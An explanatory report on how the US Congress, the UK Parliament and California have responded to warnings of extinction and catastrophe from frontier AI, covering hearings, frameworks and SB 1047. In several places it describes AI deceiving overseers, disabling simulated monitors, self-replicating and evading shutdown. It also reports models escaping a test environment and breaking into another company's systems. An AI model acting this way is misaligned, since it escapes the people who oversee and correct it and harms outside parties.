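# Frontier AI risk in Congress and Parliament: how US and UK lawmakers have responded to warnings of human extinction

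## What lawmakers mean by frontier AI risk, and how a law is made in Washington and Westminster

Frontier AI risk is the danger that the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which governments and developers call frontier models, will cause harm on a very large scale. Since 2023, researchers and heads of AI companies have told lawmakers in the United States and the United Kingdom that this harm could include mass death, and some have said it could include human extinction. Lawmakers have responded with hearings, committee reports, letters and bills. As of early December 2026, neither Congress nor Parliament has passed a statute aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier models, although some American states have.

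### The kinds of risk

The *International AI Safety Report*, governments' common reference on the subject, is a scientific review that grew out of the AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. In its second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) distinguish harm that people cause on purpose from harm that results when a system malfunctions.

Misuse includes using a model to write malicious code, commit fraud or work out how to make a pathogen. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because, after testing them, they could not rule out that the models might help a novice develop a biological weapon. Accidents happen without bad intent, as when a model invents a fact or writes faulty code. The damage can grow when the system is acting by itself and nobody steps in soon enough. Loss of control is an extreme malfunction in which one or more AI systems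 operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control would be extremely difficult or impossible.

According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control would require three things together. The system would need abilities such as deceiving its overseers, planning over long periods and copying itself to other computers. It would also need a tendency to use those abilities against people's wishes, and somebody would have to deploy it where it could do damage, for instance with access to cloud computing or a power grid. The tendency might come from a person who instructs the system to escape, so misuse and loss of control can overlap. The more common worry is misalignment, where a model acquires goals that conflict with what its makers intended. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went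 to the old spot.

Experts who fear extinction extend this reasoning to far more capable systems. Training produces behavior that nobody wrote line by line, so a model's real goal may differ from the intended one without anyone noticing. A capable system with such a goal would pursue it more successfully if it misled its overseers and avoided shutdown, and competition gives companies and states a reason to grant it wide access before anyone has good tests for hidden goals. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little human involvement, would leave less time to correct mistakes. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, in a post reproduced in Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Skeptics reply that AI systems will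 never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. On evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that systems still lacked those abilities. Models had deceived people and disabled simulated monitors in laboratory settings, but they usually failed in basic ways or got caught. In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) recounts. The episode weakens the view that such behavior happens only in staged experiments, but it does not settle whether a system could defeat a determined human response, as the extinction argument requires.

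Most bills aim at catastrophic risk, which is a much broader category, and each sets its own threshold for it. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, supplies an example. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of a few forms:

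- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- the model's evasion of control by its developer or user.

Extinction would qualify, but so would an incident that seriously injures 51 people, so a legislator who finds talk of extinction absurd can still vote for such a law. Someone who does expect extinction may find the law too weak, since a duty to report incidents is of little use if the first serious one kills everyone. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, lists loss of control itself as a "critical safety incident," along with a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's monitoring.

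A smaller group of bills would ban superintelligence, broadly an AI that exceeds human ability across most domains, but their definitions differ. A Senate bill uses roughly that definition but also covers any system capable of threatening or displacing the federal government, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A British bill covers systems that can seriously damage national security because they can displace or circumvent human authorities, regardless of how intelligent they are, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

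Drafters also need a test for which models a law covers. They usually set a compute threshold, such as 10^26 operations used in training, above which the law's duties apply. The threshold is practical because a developer can estimate a model's training compute in advance, but compute is only a proxy for danger. Bengio and colleagues found that gains in capability since January 2025 had come increasingly from refining models after their initial training and from giving them more computing power when they run. A newer model below a threshold may therefore be more capable than an older one above it.

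### The path of a bill in Washington

Congress has two chambers, the 435-member House of Representatives and the 100-member Senate. Any member may introduce a bill, and both chambers must pass it in identical words before it goes to the President. Few bills follow the textbook sequence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress*, but the sequence shows where a bill can stop.

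Each chamber refers a new bill to the committee responsible for its subject. The committee's chair, always a member of the majority party, decides which bills the committee takes up, and there are far more than it can study in detail. The committee may hold a hearing, where members question invited witnesses. A hearing draws attention to an issue, but members don't vote on the bill there, and a bill can advance without one. They vote at a markup, first on amendments and then on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to pass. AI bills face a particular difficulty because AI touches national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, and the committees responsible for these areas rarely act together, as the news agency AFP observed in *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*, published in The Straits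 Times.

A bill that leaves committee is not guaranteed a floor vote. In the House, the majority party's leaders choose which bills reach the floor. They can use a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but requires a two-thirds majority. Alternatively, they can ask the Rules Committee, where their party holds nine of the 13 seats, to write special terms for considering the bill, which then needs only a simple majority to pass.

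The Senate gives individual members more power to obstruct. Its rules set no limit on most debates, so opponents can prolong one indefinitely, a tactic known as the filibuster. To end debate, 16 senators must sign a motion for *cloture*. The Senate votes on the motion two session days later, and it usually needs 60 votes to pass. If it succeeds, up to 30 more hours of consideration follow before a final vote, which takes only a simple majority. This means 41 senators can stop a bill that 59 support. They often have two chances to do so, because the decision to take up a bill is also open to debate. The Senate can avoid this procedure by unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse.

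The President may sign the bill or veto it. Congress can override a veto only by a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which it seldom achieves, so a President who opposes AI regulation can discourage a bill long before it reaches the White House. Bills that have not become law lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, and the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

These obstacles explain the appeal of must-pass bills, which Congress passes every year. The best known is the defense authorization act. Leaders make time for it, and Senate rules generally allow amendments on unrelated subjects, so a senator can try to attach an AI measure that would never get floor time alone. But once the Senate has voted for cloture, only amendments relevant to the bill are allowed, and negotiators from the two chambers can drop a provision when they settle the final text.

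US states can pass AI laws within their own powers unless federal law overrides them, which is called preemption. Congress can override all state laws on a subject, or it can set a minimum standard and leave stronger state laws in force (floor preemption). A federal bill that imposes weak duties and overrides all state AI laws could leave developers with fewer obligations than they have now, so some people who want regulation oppose particular federal AI bills.

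### The path of a bill in Westminster

The British Parliament also has two chambers, the elected House of Commons and the unelected House of Lords, but the government comes from the Commons and normally has a majority there. A major law usually starts as a promise in a party's election manifesto. After the election, and then at the start of each session of roughly a year, the monarch reads the King's Speech, which sets out the bills ministers plan to introduce, as the Office of the Leader of the House of Commons' *Guide to Parliamentary Work* explains. A promise left out of the speech will probably not become law in that session, though ministers may add bills later.

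A government bill is debated in principle at second reading, examined in detail in committee, opened to further amendments at the report stage and put to a final vote. It then goes through similar stages in the other House. Members may propose amendments throughout, but in the Commons committee party managers tell MPs how to vote, so most successful changes come from the government. The Lords is more independent and can pass an amendment that a minister does not want, but the Commons can reject it. By convention, peers also do not vote down a bill that the governing party promised in its manifesto. Peers can use a bill on a related subject to raise AI, though their rules on relevance are tighter than the U.S. Senate's.

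Ministers control the Commons timetable under Standing Order 14, which provides that "government business shall have precedence at every sitting," with set exceptions for opposition parties and backbenchers, the MPs who hold no ministerial or party post. In *Taking Back Control*, Russell and Gover trace the rule in its current form to 1902 and note that ministers also choose the dates of the excepted days. During the Brexit disputes, the government withheld opposition time for five months. Russell and Gover argue that a majority of MPs should set the agenda instead. The case for the existing rule rests on the government's electoral mandate. The Conservative MP Jacob Rees-Mogg told a parliamentary committee, in published evidence, that making law should not be easy and that winning a place in the ballot for backbenchers' bills gives an MP the right to introduce "a Bill, not an Act."

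An MP or peer who is not a minister can bring a private member's bill, but few of these bills become law. Each session, twenty MPs win the best slots in a lottery. Others may make a ten-minute speech for a bill, and any MP may present one without debate. All these bills compete for time on 13 Fridays. Of the 2,516 introduced between 2010 and 2024, 110 became law, five of them through the ten-minute route, according to the Institute for Government's *Private members' bills*. Opponents can usually block a bill without winning a vote, by talking until time runs out. Supporters can force a decision only if 100 MPs back them, and few MPs attend on Fridays. A bill that requires new public spending also needs a resolution that only the government can propose.

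A bill can fail even when a majority of MPs support it. In November 2024, MPs voted 330 to 275 for the principle of a private member's bill on assisted dying, and they passed it the following June. Peers then tabled more than 1,200 amendments, and the session ended before they had finished. Ministers can ask the Commons to carry a government bill over into the next session, but a private member's bill lapses, as the Institute for Government's *What has happened to the assisted dying bill?* explains.

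A backbencher can use a private member's bill to publicize a cause and make ministers state a position, even if it does not become law. Dixon and Griffiths (2024) distinguish bills with a "functional" role, which is to become law, from those with an "expressive" one, and find that Westminster's procedures lean toward the expressive role. Private members' bills have occasionally changed the law. One legalized abortion in Britain in 1967, when governments were readier to leave social questions to backbenchers.

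Other proceedings in Parliament put pressure on the government but don't make law. Cross-party select committees take evidence and publish recommendations. The government is expected to reply but may reject their advice. Peers can debate subjects of their choice in the Lords, and MPs can do the same in Westminster Hall, a second debating room where a minister has to answer but MPs don't vote on policy. A campaign for a law in Britain mainly has to persuade the ministers who control the legislative program. In the United States, it has to win over a committee chair, the leaders of each chamber and usually 60 senators, and then avoid a veto.

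### The ladder of engagement

Because so few bills reach a vote, most evidence of what lawmakers think about AI risk comes from smaller acts, which can be roughly ranked by how much they require of a politician.

A briefing takes about an hour, is often private, and commits nobody who attends to anything. A public statement puts a lawmaker's view on the record, where opponents and journalists can find it later, but the lawmaker chooses the words and can keep them vague. In September 2026 the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, asked for a classified briefing on frontier AI and said that Congress must act if the President would not, The Straits Times reported. His statement publicly committed him to action, but not to any particular law.

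Lawmakers who sign a letter accept someone else's wording and, usually, a definite request, but they share the political risk with the other signatories. That month, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, and the government declined (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Ministers could not have signed, because collective responsibility requires them to support government policy in public. A missing name may therefore reflect a person's job more than their opinion.

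Sponsoring a bill ties a politician to legal text, with definitions and penalties that critics can attack line by line. Members of Congress look for co-sponsors before introducing a bill to show that it has support. Co-sponsoring commits a member to less than leading the effort does, especially if nobody expects the bill to advance. A British MP who uses a place in the ballot for private members' bills gives up the chance to promote a different bill.

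Voting is usually the politically riskiest step, since it can change the law and may mean defying party leaders, donors or voters. It is also the hardest to interpret. An American legislator who votes on the annual defense bill accepts or rejects hundreds of provisions at once, and an AI measure may be one of them.

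## 2023 and 2024: warnings of extinction reach both legislatures

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement signed by several hundred researchers, executives and public figures, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. The first names listed in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern neural networks, followed by the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

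Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, was the only member of Congress to sign the statement. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a hereditary peer, signed from the House of Lords. The organizers kept it to one short sentence because they thought people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. Signatories had to accept that extinction deserved attention but did not have to agree on a remedy. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that governments should set up institutions early, noting that few people had thought about pandemics before COVID-19. In June, Lieu and a Republican colleague, Ken Buck, introduced a bill to create an expert commission that would recommend AI rules, but it never left committee.

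### Senators question the companies and the scientists

On May 16, two weeks before the statement appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Its chair was Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and its senior Republican was Josh Hawley of Missouri. Thirteen senators attended, including four from outside the subcommittee.

Extinction came up early, but the discussion quickly turned to jobs. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Blumenthal read Altman a past remark of his calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare, and asked what Altman's was. Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and industry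 critic who was also testifying, said that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had yet to say what was. Altman replied that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world" and that the technology could "go quite wrong." He did not mention extinction, although he signed the statement two weeks later.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, came closest to asking about extinction directly. He told the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology, deliberately or not, "to kill all of us," and asked each of them for two or three rules. Altman proposed a federal agency that would license any project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the license. He also wanted independent audits and safety tests, including one for whether a model can copy itself and escape. When Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked how a law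 should define the models it covers, Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest and a capability threshold more accurate. His examples of dangerous capabilities were manipulating people's beliefs and helping to create new biological agents.

Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one American regulators apply to medicines, and an agency able to recall products. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular applications of AI, such as its use in elections, and saw no need for a new agency.

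The senators also disagreed about the agency, but not along party lines. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared a frontier model to a nuclear power plant, which nobody may build without a license. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, warned that companies would "run circles around" a regulator that lacked scientists. Hawley expected the companies to capture any agency that oversaw them and asked why Congress did not simply let injured people sue. Altman acknowledged that badly designed rules could slow American firms relative to China's and burden startups more than OpenAI. These objections came from people who broadly favored regulation, and its opponents later made them more harshly.

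Near the end of the hearing, Marcus said that participants had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk." Fortune (2023) reported the same day that there was no immediate sign of sweeping new rules from Congress.

The second hearing, on July 25, addressed extinction more directly. Blumenthal said in his opening remarks that the witnesses' written testimony described dangers up to "potentially even human extinction." He welcomed the safety commitments by seven AI companies that the White House had announced four days earlier, but called them "unspecific and unenforceable," according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record.

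Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the senators that truly autonomous models might one day threaten humanity, but he concentrated on biological weapons because that danger was severe and near. Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months testing whether models could supply the steps in making such a weapon that a person cannot find through Google or in textbooks. The models supplied some of them, unreliably. If the trend continued, Amodei expected a substantial risk that systems two to three years later would supply all of them. He asked Congress to require safety tests before release, some of them run by outside parties and government security experts, and to pay for research into testing, because nobody could yet find every dangerous behavior in advance. His forecast held up in part. By 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would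 give such help, though they had not shown that the models would.

Bengio thought human-level AI might be a few years or a few decades away. He wanted licenses for developers. He also wanted laboratories in several allied countries to develop defenses against "rogue AIs," so that if one government stopped being democratic, it would not have sole control of the results. He estimated that good regulation might reduce the chance of a rogue AI a hundredfold, but he did not explain how he reached that figure.

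Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a kill switch that operators would have to use if a system broke into other computers or replicated itself. He also wanted regulators to take a system off the market if it broke certain rules, and to keep it off until its maker could show that the violation would not recur. He estimated that investors were putting roughly $10 billion a month into startups pursuing general AI, which no public research budget could match. But he argued that a company that might lose its product would have a strong reason to spend its own money on understanding how the product worked.

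No witness on the panel doubted the danger, so the senators had little opportunity to test the witnesses' premises against each other. The senators also soon turned to other subjects. Hawley asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, the supply of chips from Taiwan and the pay of contract workers in Kenya, and he called control of AI by a few corporations "the true nightmare." Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked about election deepfakes and phone scams. Only five senators attended, though many were traveling back to Washington that day.

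### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

On September 8, 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley announced a one-page plan based on the hearings. The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk purposes, such as facial recognition. To get a license, a developer would need programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants, and conflict-of-interest rules for its staff at least partly addressed Hawley's worry about regulatory capture. The plan also included Hawley's other idea, letting people harmed by AI sue.

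The framework was a set of principles, with no compute threshold, no penalties and no definition of an unacceptable risk. In July, "safety brakes" had meant a way to shut down a system that was spreading like a virus. In the framework, the phrase covered telling people when AI is making a decision about them and letting them ask for a human review. The framework did not mention extinction or loss of control, the witnesses' gravest concern. A regulator with licensing power could still have refused to license a model on those grounds, but the framework did not require it to.

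"Make no mistake, there will be regulation," Senator Blumenthal, the chair, said at a third hearing that month (*Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*). He hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year (Inside Privacy, 2023). He and Hawley did not introduce a licensing bill in that Congress, but they had already introduced a narrower bill that would have denied AI companies the immunity that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives social media platforms. When Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent in December, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked it.

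The two senators revived parts of the plan in 2025. In July they proposed a right to sue AI companies that take creators' copyrighted work, according to Senator Hawley's office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech* (2025). In September they proposed compulsory federal evaluation of advanced systems before commercial use, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Unlike the framework, the September bill addressed the risk of loss of control. It would require developers to submit their systems for tests of that risk and of weaponization, according to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*.

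### A closed forum on "doomsday scenarios"

Meanwhile, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich held a separate series of nine private meetings called AI Insight Forums. The eighth, on December 6, 2023, dealt with long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios." In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) set aside the first hour for the risks and the second for solutions. He said the aim was not to cause panic and asked the guests to avoid the usual comparisons with electricity or nuclear power. He also asked whether other countries would follow if the United States slowed the development of systems more intelligent than people.

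There is no public transcript. The written statements do, however, show a real dispute, which the July hearing had lacked.

Malo Bourgon ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. In his *Written statement*, Bourgon (2023) argued that once machines match people at a task such as chess, they soon far surpass them, and he expected the same in scientific research, persuasion and the pursuit of power. He also argued that engineers train current models without understanding how they work, and so cannot reliably give the models the goals they intend. He concluded that if developers built smarter-than-human AI before solving that problem, the "most likely outcome" was human extinction, though he said the systems of 2023 posed no such threat.

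His proposals went well beyond licensing. He wanted a registry of where advanced chips are and who owns them, and an international coalition whose members would neither build such AI nor allow anyone else to build it until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. Governments and militaries would not be exempt. Bourgon also found a gap in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which told developers to report the results of their safety tests but did not clearly require them to run any. A company could therefore avoid reporting bad results by not testing.

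Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also submitted written statements. Bengio (2023) stressed the speed of progress, recalling that the leading model of 2019 could not reliably count to ten. Russell (2023) drew partly on his July testimony.

Martin Casado, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, saw the warnings themselves as the threat. *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (Casado, 2023) argued that "AI doomerism" came with little or no data, distracted from cybersecurity and consumer protection, and would lead to licensing rules that large companies could exploit against startups. Casado also feared that restraint would let China take the lead. He defended open-source AI, which anyone may inspect and modify, as safer because many people can look for flaws. His argument about startups has merit, and Altman and Marcus had conceded much of it in May. His reassurance about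 safety is much weaker. He wrote that the industry had recently solved the "blackbox" problem of explaining how models reach their conclusions, but he offered no evidence, and Russell had testified five months earlier that the internal workings of large language models remained a mystery.

Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, took a more moderate line. Omaar (2023) compared fear of "God-like AI" with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The analogy shows that a frightening story can spread without being true, but it does not show much about AI. To explain why the collider was safe, physicists could point out that cosmic rays had been producing similar collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years. AI researchers have no comparable argument.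 Omaar did not rely on the analogy alone. She proposed an institute to define human-level general AI, test for it and plan what to do if somebody built it, because experts disagreed and policymakers could not tell who was right.

Omaar and Bourgon therefore agreed that the government should learn to measure what these systems can do, but they disagreed about what it should forbid in the meantime. Schumer's group did not settle that question. Bourgon's condition that nobody build such a system until scientists agree it is safe reappeared in 2026 in proposals to ban superintelligence.

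### What Congress wrote down in 2024

On April 16, 2024, Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King published the most specific congressional plan of the period, a framework for "extreme" AI risks. It covered only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either broadly capable or built for work in one of those fields. Developers would have had to notify the government of their training plans and get a license before release, and sellers of large amounts of computing hardware would have had to report purchases. The senators left open whether the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a coordinating body or a new agency should oversee these rules.

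The four senators left out bias, deepfakes and jobs, and so avoided the disputes that had taken up much of the 2023 hearings. They also left out loss of control, except where it might lead to one of the four listed harms. On December 19, Romney and his colleagues, joined by the Democrat Maggie Hassan, introduced the plan as a bill that would have created a safety review office in the Commerce Department. The bill lapsed when the Congress ended 15 days later. Romney, its best-known Republican supporter, retired at the same time.

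Schumer's group published its roadmap in May 2024. Its boldest recommendation was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development outside defense. On extreme risk, it mostly asked Senate committees to do more work. They were to consider when the government should require an evaluation before a model's release, define artificial general intelligence, estimate how likely and how dangerous it is, and then develop a policy. The summary of National Journal's *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away* explained that the four senators had left most of the bill-writing to the committees, although Schumer had held the forums partly to get around the divided committee system.

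A House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats reported on December 17. Its chairs were Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu. The report makes 89 recommendations and favors regulating AI step by step, through the agencies that already oversee each industry. It does not propose licensing frontier models or requiring developers to test them before release. Lieu's signature on the extinction statement may have reflected his own view, but the report had to be acceptable to members of both parties.

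Less ambitious bills got further. In the summer and fall of 2024, committees in both chambers approved measures to give a permanent legal basis to the new federal AI Safety Institute, which tested models with their developers' consent. Supporters could not get them to a final vote or into the defense authorization act, partly because Congress had little floor time in an election year and the argument over licensing was unsettled. The voluntary commitments and Biden's order also probably made a statute seem less urgent. The November election removed much of the remaining momentum, since Donald Trump had campaigned on repealing the order and did so on his first day in office. California's legislature had moved faster, passing a frontier safety bill, SB 1047, in August, but the governor vetoed it.

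### Britain: a summit without a statute

The British government decided in March 2023 to rely on existing regulators for AI. That August, the House of Commons science committee, chaired by the Conservative MP Greg Clark, listed 12 challenges that a policy on AI would have to meet. Bias came first and the "existential challenge" last. The committee wrote, without endorsing the view, that some people see AI as a major threat to human life, and that if they might be right, the rules have to protect national security. It asked ministers to put a short AI bill in the King's Speech in November, warning that other countries' rules might otherwise become the standard. The speech contained no such bill.

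Prime Minister Rishi Sunak took the risk of extinction more seriously in public than most legislators did. In October 2023 he said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity could lose control of a superintelligence. He did not propose legislation in response, arguing that the government first had to understand the technology before it could write sensible laws. On November 1 and 2 he hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a nonbinding declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm."

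The summit did leave two institutions behind. Sunak formed the AI Safety Institute from an existing government task force to test advanced models, and ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The other institution was an international scientific review, which became the *International AI Safety Report* under Bengio. A month after the summit, Omaar was doubtful about the review. She wrote that climate scientists could reach consensus because they understood the mechanism of warming, whereas a panel on AI safety might find only "a brittle consensus in a thin research environment." The report has dealt with this partly by setting out where experts disagree.

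In February 2024 the Lords communications committee, chaired by the Conservative peer Tina Stowell, rejected the previous autumn's emphasis on existential risk. In its report on large language models, the committee called fears about human existence exaggerated and concluded that ministers had focused too much on a narrow view of safety at the expense of economic opportunity. It thought a catastrophe that killed thousands of people in Britain was unlikely within three years, though it could not rule one out. It considered an existential catastrophe almost certain not to happen in that time and "highly likely not within the next decade." Concern about such a catastrophe, it said, "must not distract" the government from nearer risks, such as easier cyberattacks and fraud.

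British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" for a probability of roughly 80 to 90%. If the peers meant the phrase in that sense, their forecast left room for a one-in-ten chance of existential catastrophe within ten years. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave a similar estimate in 2026, and the public took it as a grave warning. The committee and the people it thought alarmist may therefore have disagreed less about the odds than about how much a government should do about a small chance of such a catastrophe. The peers also recommended compulsory safety tests for the riskiest models and asked the AI Safety Institute to publish warning signs of catastrophic risk. They had noticed that no reliable indicators existed, which is hard to reconcile with a confident ten-year forecast.

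The same month, ministers accepted that developers of the most capable general-purpose systems would probably have to be put under legal duties eventually, but declined to set a date. In May, in its last report before the general election, Clark's committee said it was worried by suggestions that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release. Testing was voluntary, and the institute had no legal power to insist on it. The committee advised the next government to be ready to legislate. Labour, which won in July, had promised in its manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful models.

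## 2024 to mid-2026: state laws on frontier models and the attempts to override them

While committees in Congress were approving bills on voluntary testing, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have let the state sue frontier developers over catastrophic harm. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Newsom signed a milder law a year later, and New York then rewrote its own law to resemble it. Since 2025 the Trump administration and much of the technology industry have tried to override state AI laws in general, but so far no federal statute does so.

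### SB 1047 and the duty of reasonable care

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if that computation cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data), if this took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A state agency could have revised the compute figures from 2027, but the dollar figures would have changed only with inflation. Since computation gets cheaper, models as powerful as the first covered ones would eventually have fallen outside the bill. In August 2024 no model had cost enough to qualify, according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*.

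The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm," which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Comparable harms to public safety counted too. The bill did not specify a number for "mass casualties," and it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

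Most of the duties would have begun before training. A developer would have had to secure the model against theft and write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. Before release, the developer would have had to run the tests and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat them. It could not have released a model, or used it commercially inside the company, if the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

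The developer also had to be able to shut the model down promptly, a provision that became known as the kill switch. It covered training runs and every copy under the developer's control, but not copies that others had downloaded or that had escaped to other computers. The provision would therefore have helped most with malfunctions the developer caught early, and least with the loss of control that worries people who fear extinction. The bill partly closed this gap by requiring operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers who trained or ran models there.

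Liability depended on "reasonable care," the ordinary standard in American negligence law. Earlier drafts had required "reasonable assurance" of safety, and THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) describes how the legislature softened that requirement in August. A disaster alone would not have made a developer liable. The state attorney general would have had to show that the company had failed to take reasonable care, and a court could have compared its safety protocol with those of its rivals. The main penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the computation used in training for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones, so a developer that had spent $200 million risked up to $20 million and then $60 million. The attorney general could have sought that penalty only after harm had occurred or when a violation posed an imminent threat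 to public safety, but could also have asked a court to order compliance.

### Who fought over the bill, and why Newsom vetoed it

Google, Meta, OpenAI and the startup investor Y Combinator opposed SB 1047. So did Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who advised President Biden. They argued that compliance costs would hurt startups and that fear of lawsuits would discourage companies from releasing open-source models (CalMatters, 2024). OpenAI also said that such rules should be federal, and prominent Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi and Ro Khanna, sided with the industry (Fortune, 2024). Martin Casado, the investor who had attacked "AI doomerism" in his statement to Schumer's forum, told Reuters (Tong) that the opposition was the broadest and most bipartisan he had ever seen.

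Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as Wiener's office stressed in a California State Senate press release. Other supporters included Elon Musk, former OpenAI employees and the Center for AI Safety, which had organized the 2023 extinction statement. After the legislature amended the bill, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Devon Mathis, a Republican in the Assembly, also supported it, telling colleagues that the state could not afford to lose its power grid or water systems.

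The worry about startups was weak by the final vote. A company that had spent $100 million on one training run was not a typical startup, and the August amendments exempted anyone who fine-tuned a model for less than $10 million. The worry about open-source models was stronger. A developer's duties extended to unmodified copies of its model, even those held by others, and a company such as Meta that published its models for anyone to download could not supervise what people did with them. Supporters could answer that the bill was meant to cover these copies, because nobody can recall a model after publishing it.

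The Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, according to Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024). After the summer's lobbying, the Assembly passed it on August 28 by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved the amended version the next day by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, as in Congress. The Senate vote was large enough to do so, but the Assembly vote was six short.

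Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons for the veto in his *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, and so would apply strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions. Finally, he wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. He rejected the argument that California should leave the matter to Washington, and agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

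The first reason has some merit, since a biological design tool may need far less computation than a chatbot. The second fits consumer protection better than catastrophic risk, because a model that can explain how to make a pathogen can do so in an ordinary chat window, even if no one has deployed it in a sensitive setting. The law Newsom signed in 2025 suggests that the thresholds mattered less to him than the duties, since it also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest obligations for the richest companies.

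On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts, including Li, would advise on frontier models (California Governor's Office, 2024). He also signed a law requiring the state's Office of Emergency Services to expand its work on AI threats to critical infrastructure. Wiener used the advisers' recommendations as the basis of his next bill.

### SB 53: publish a plan and keep to it

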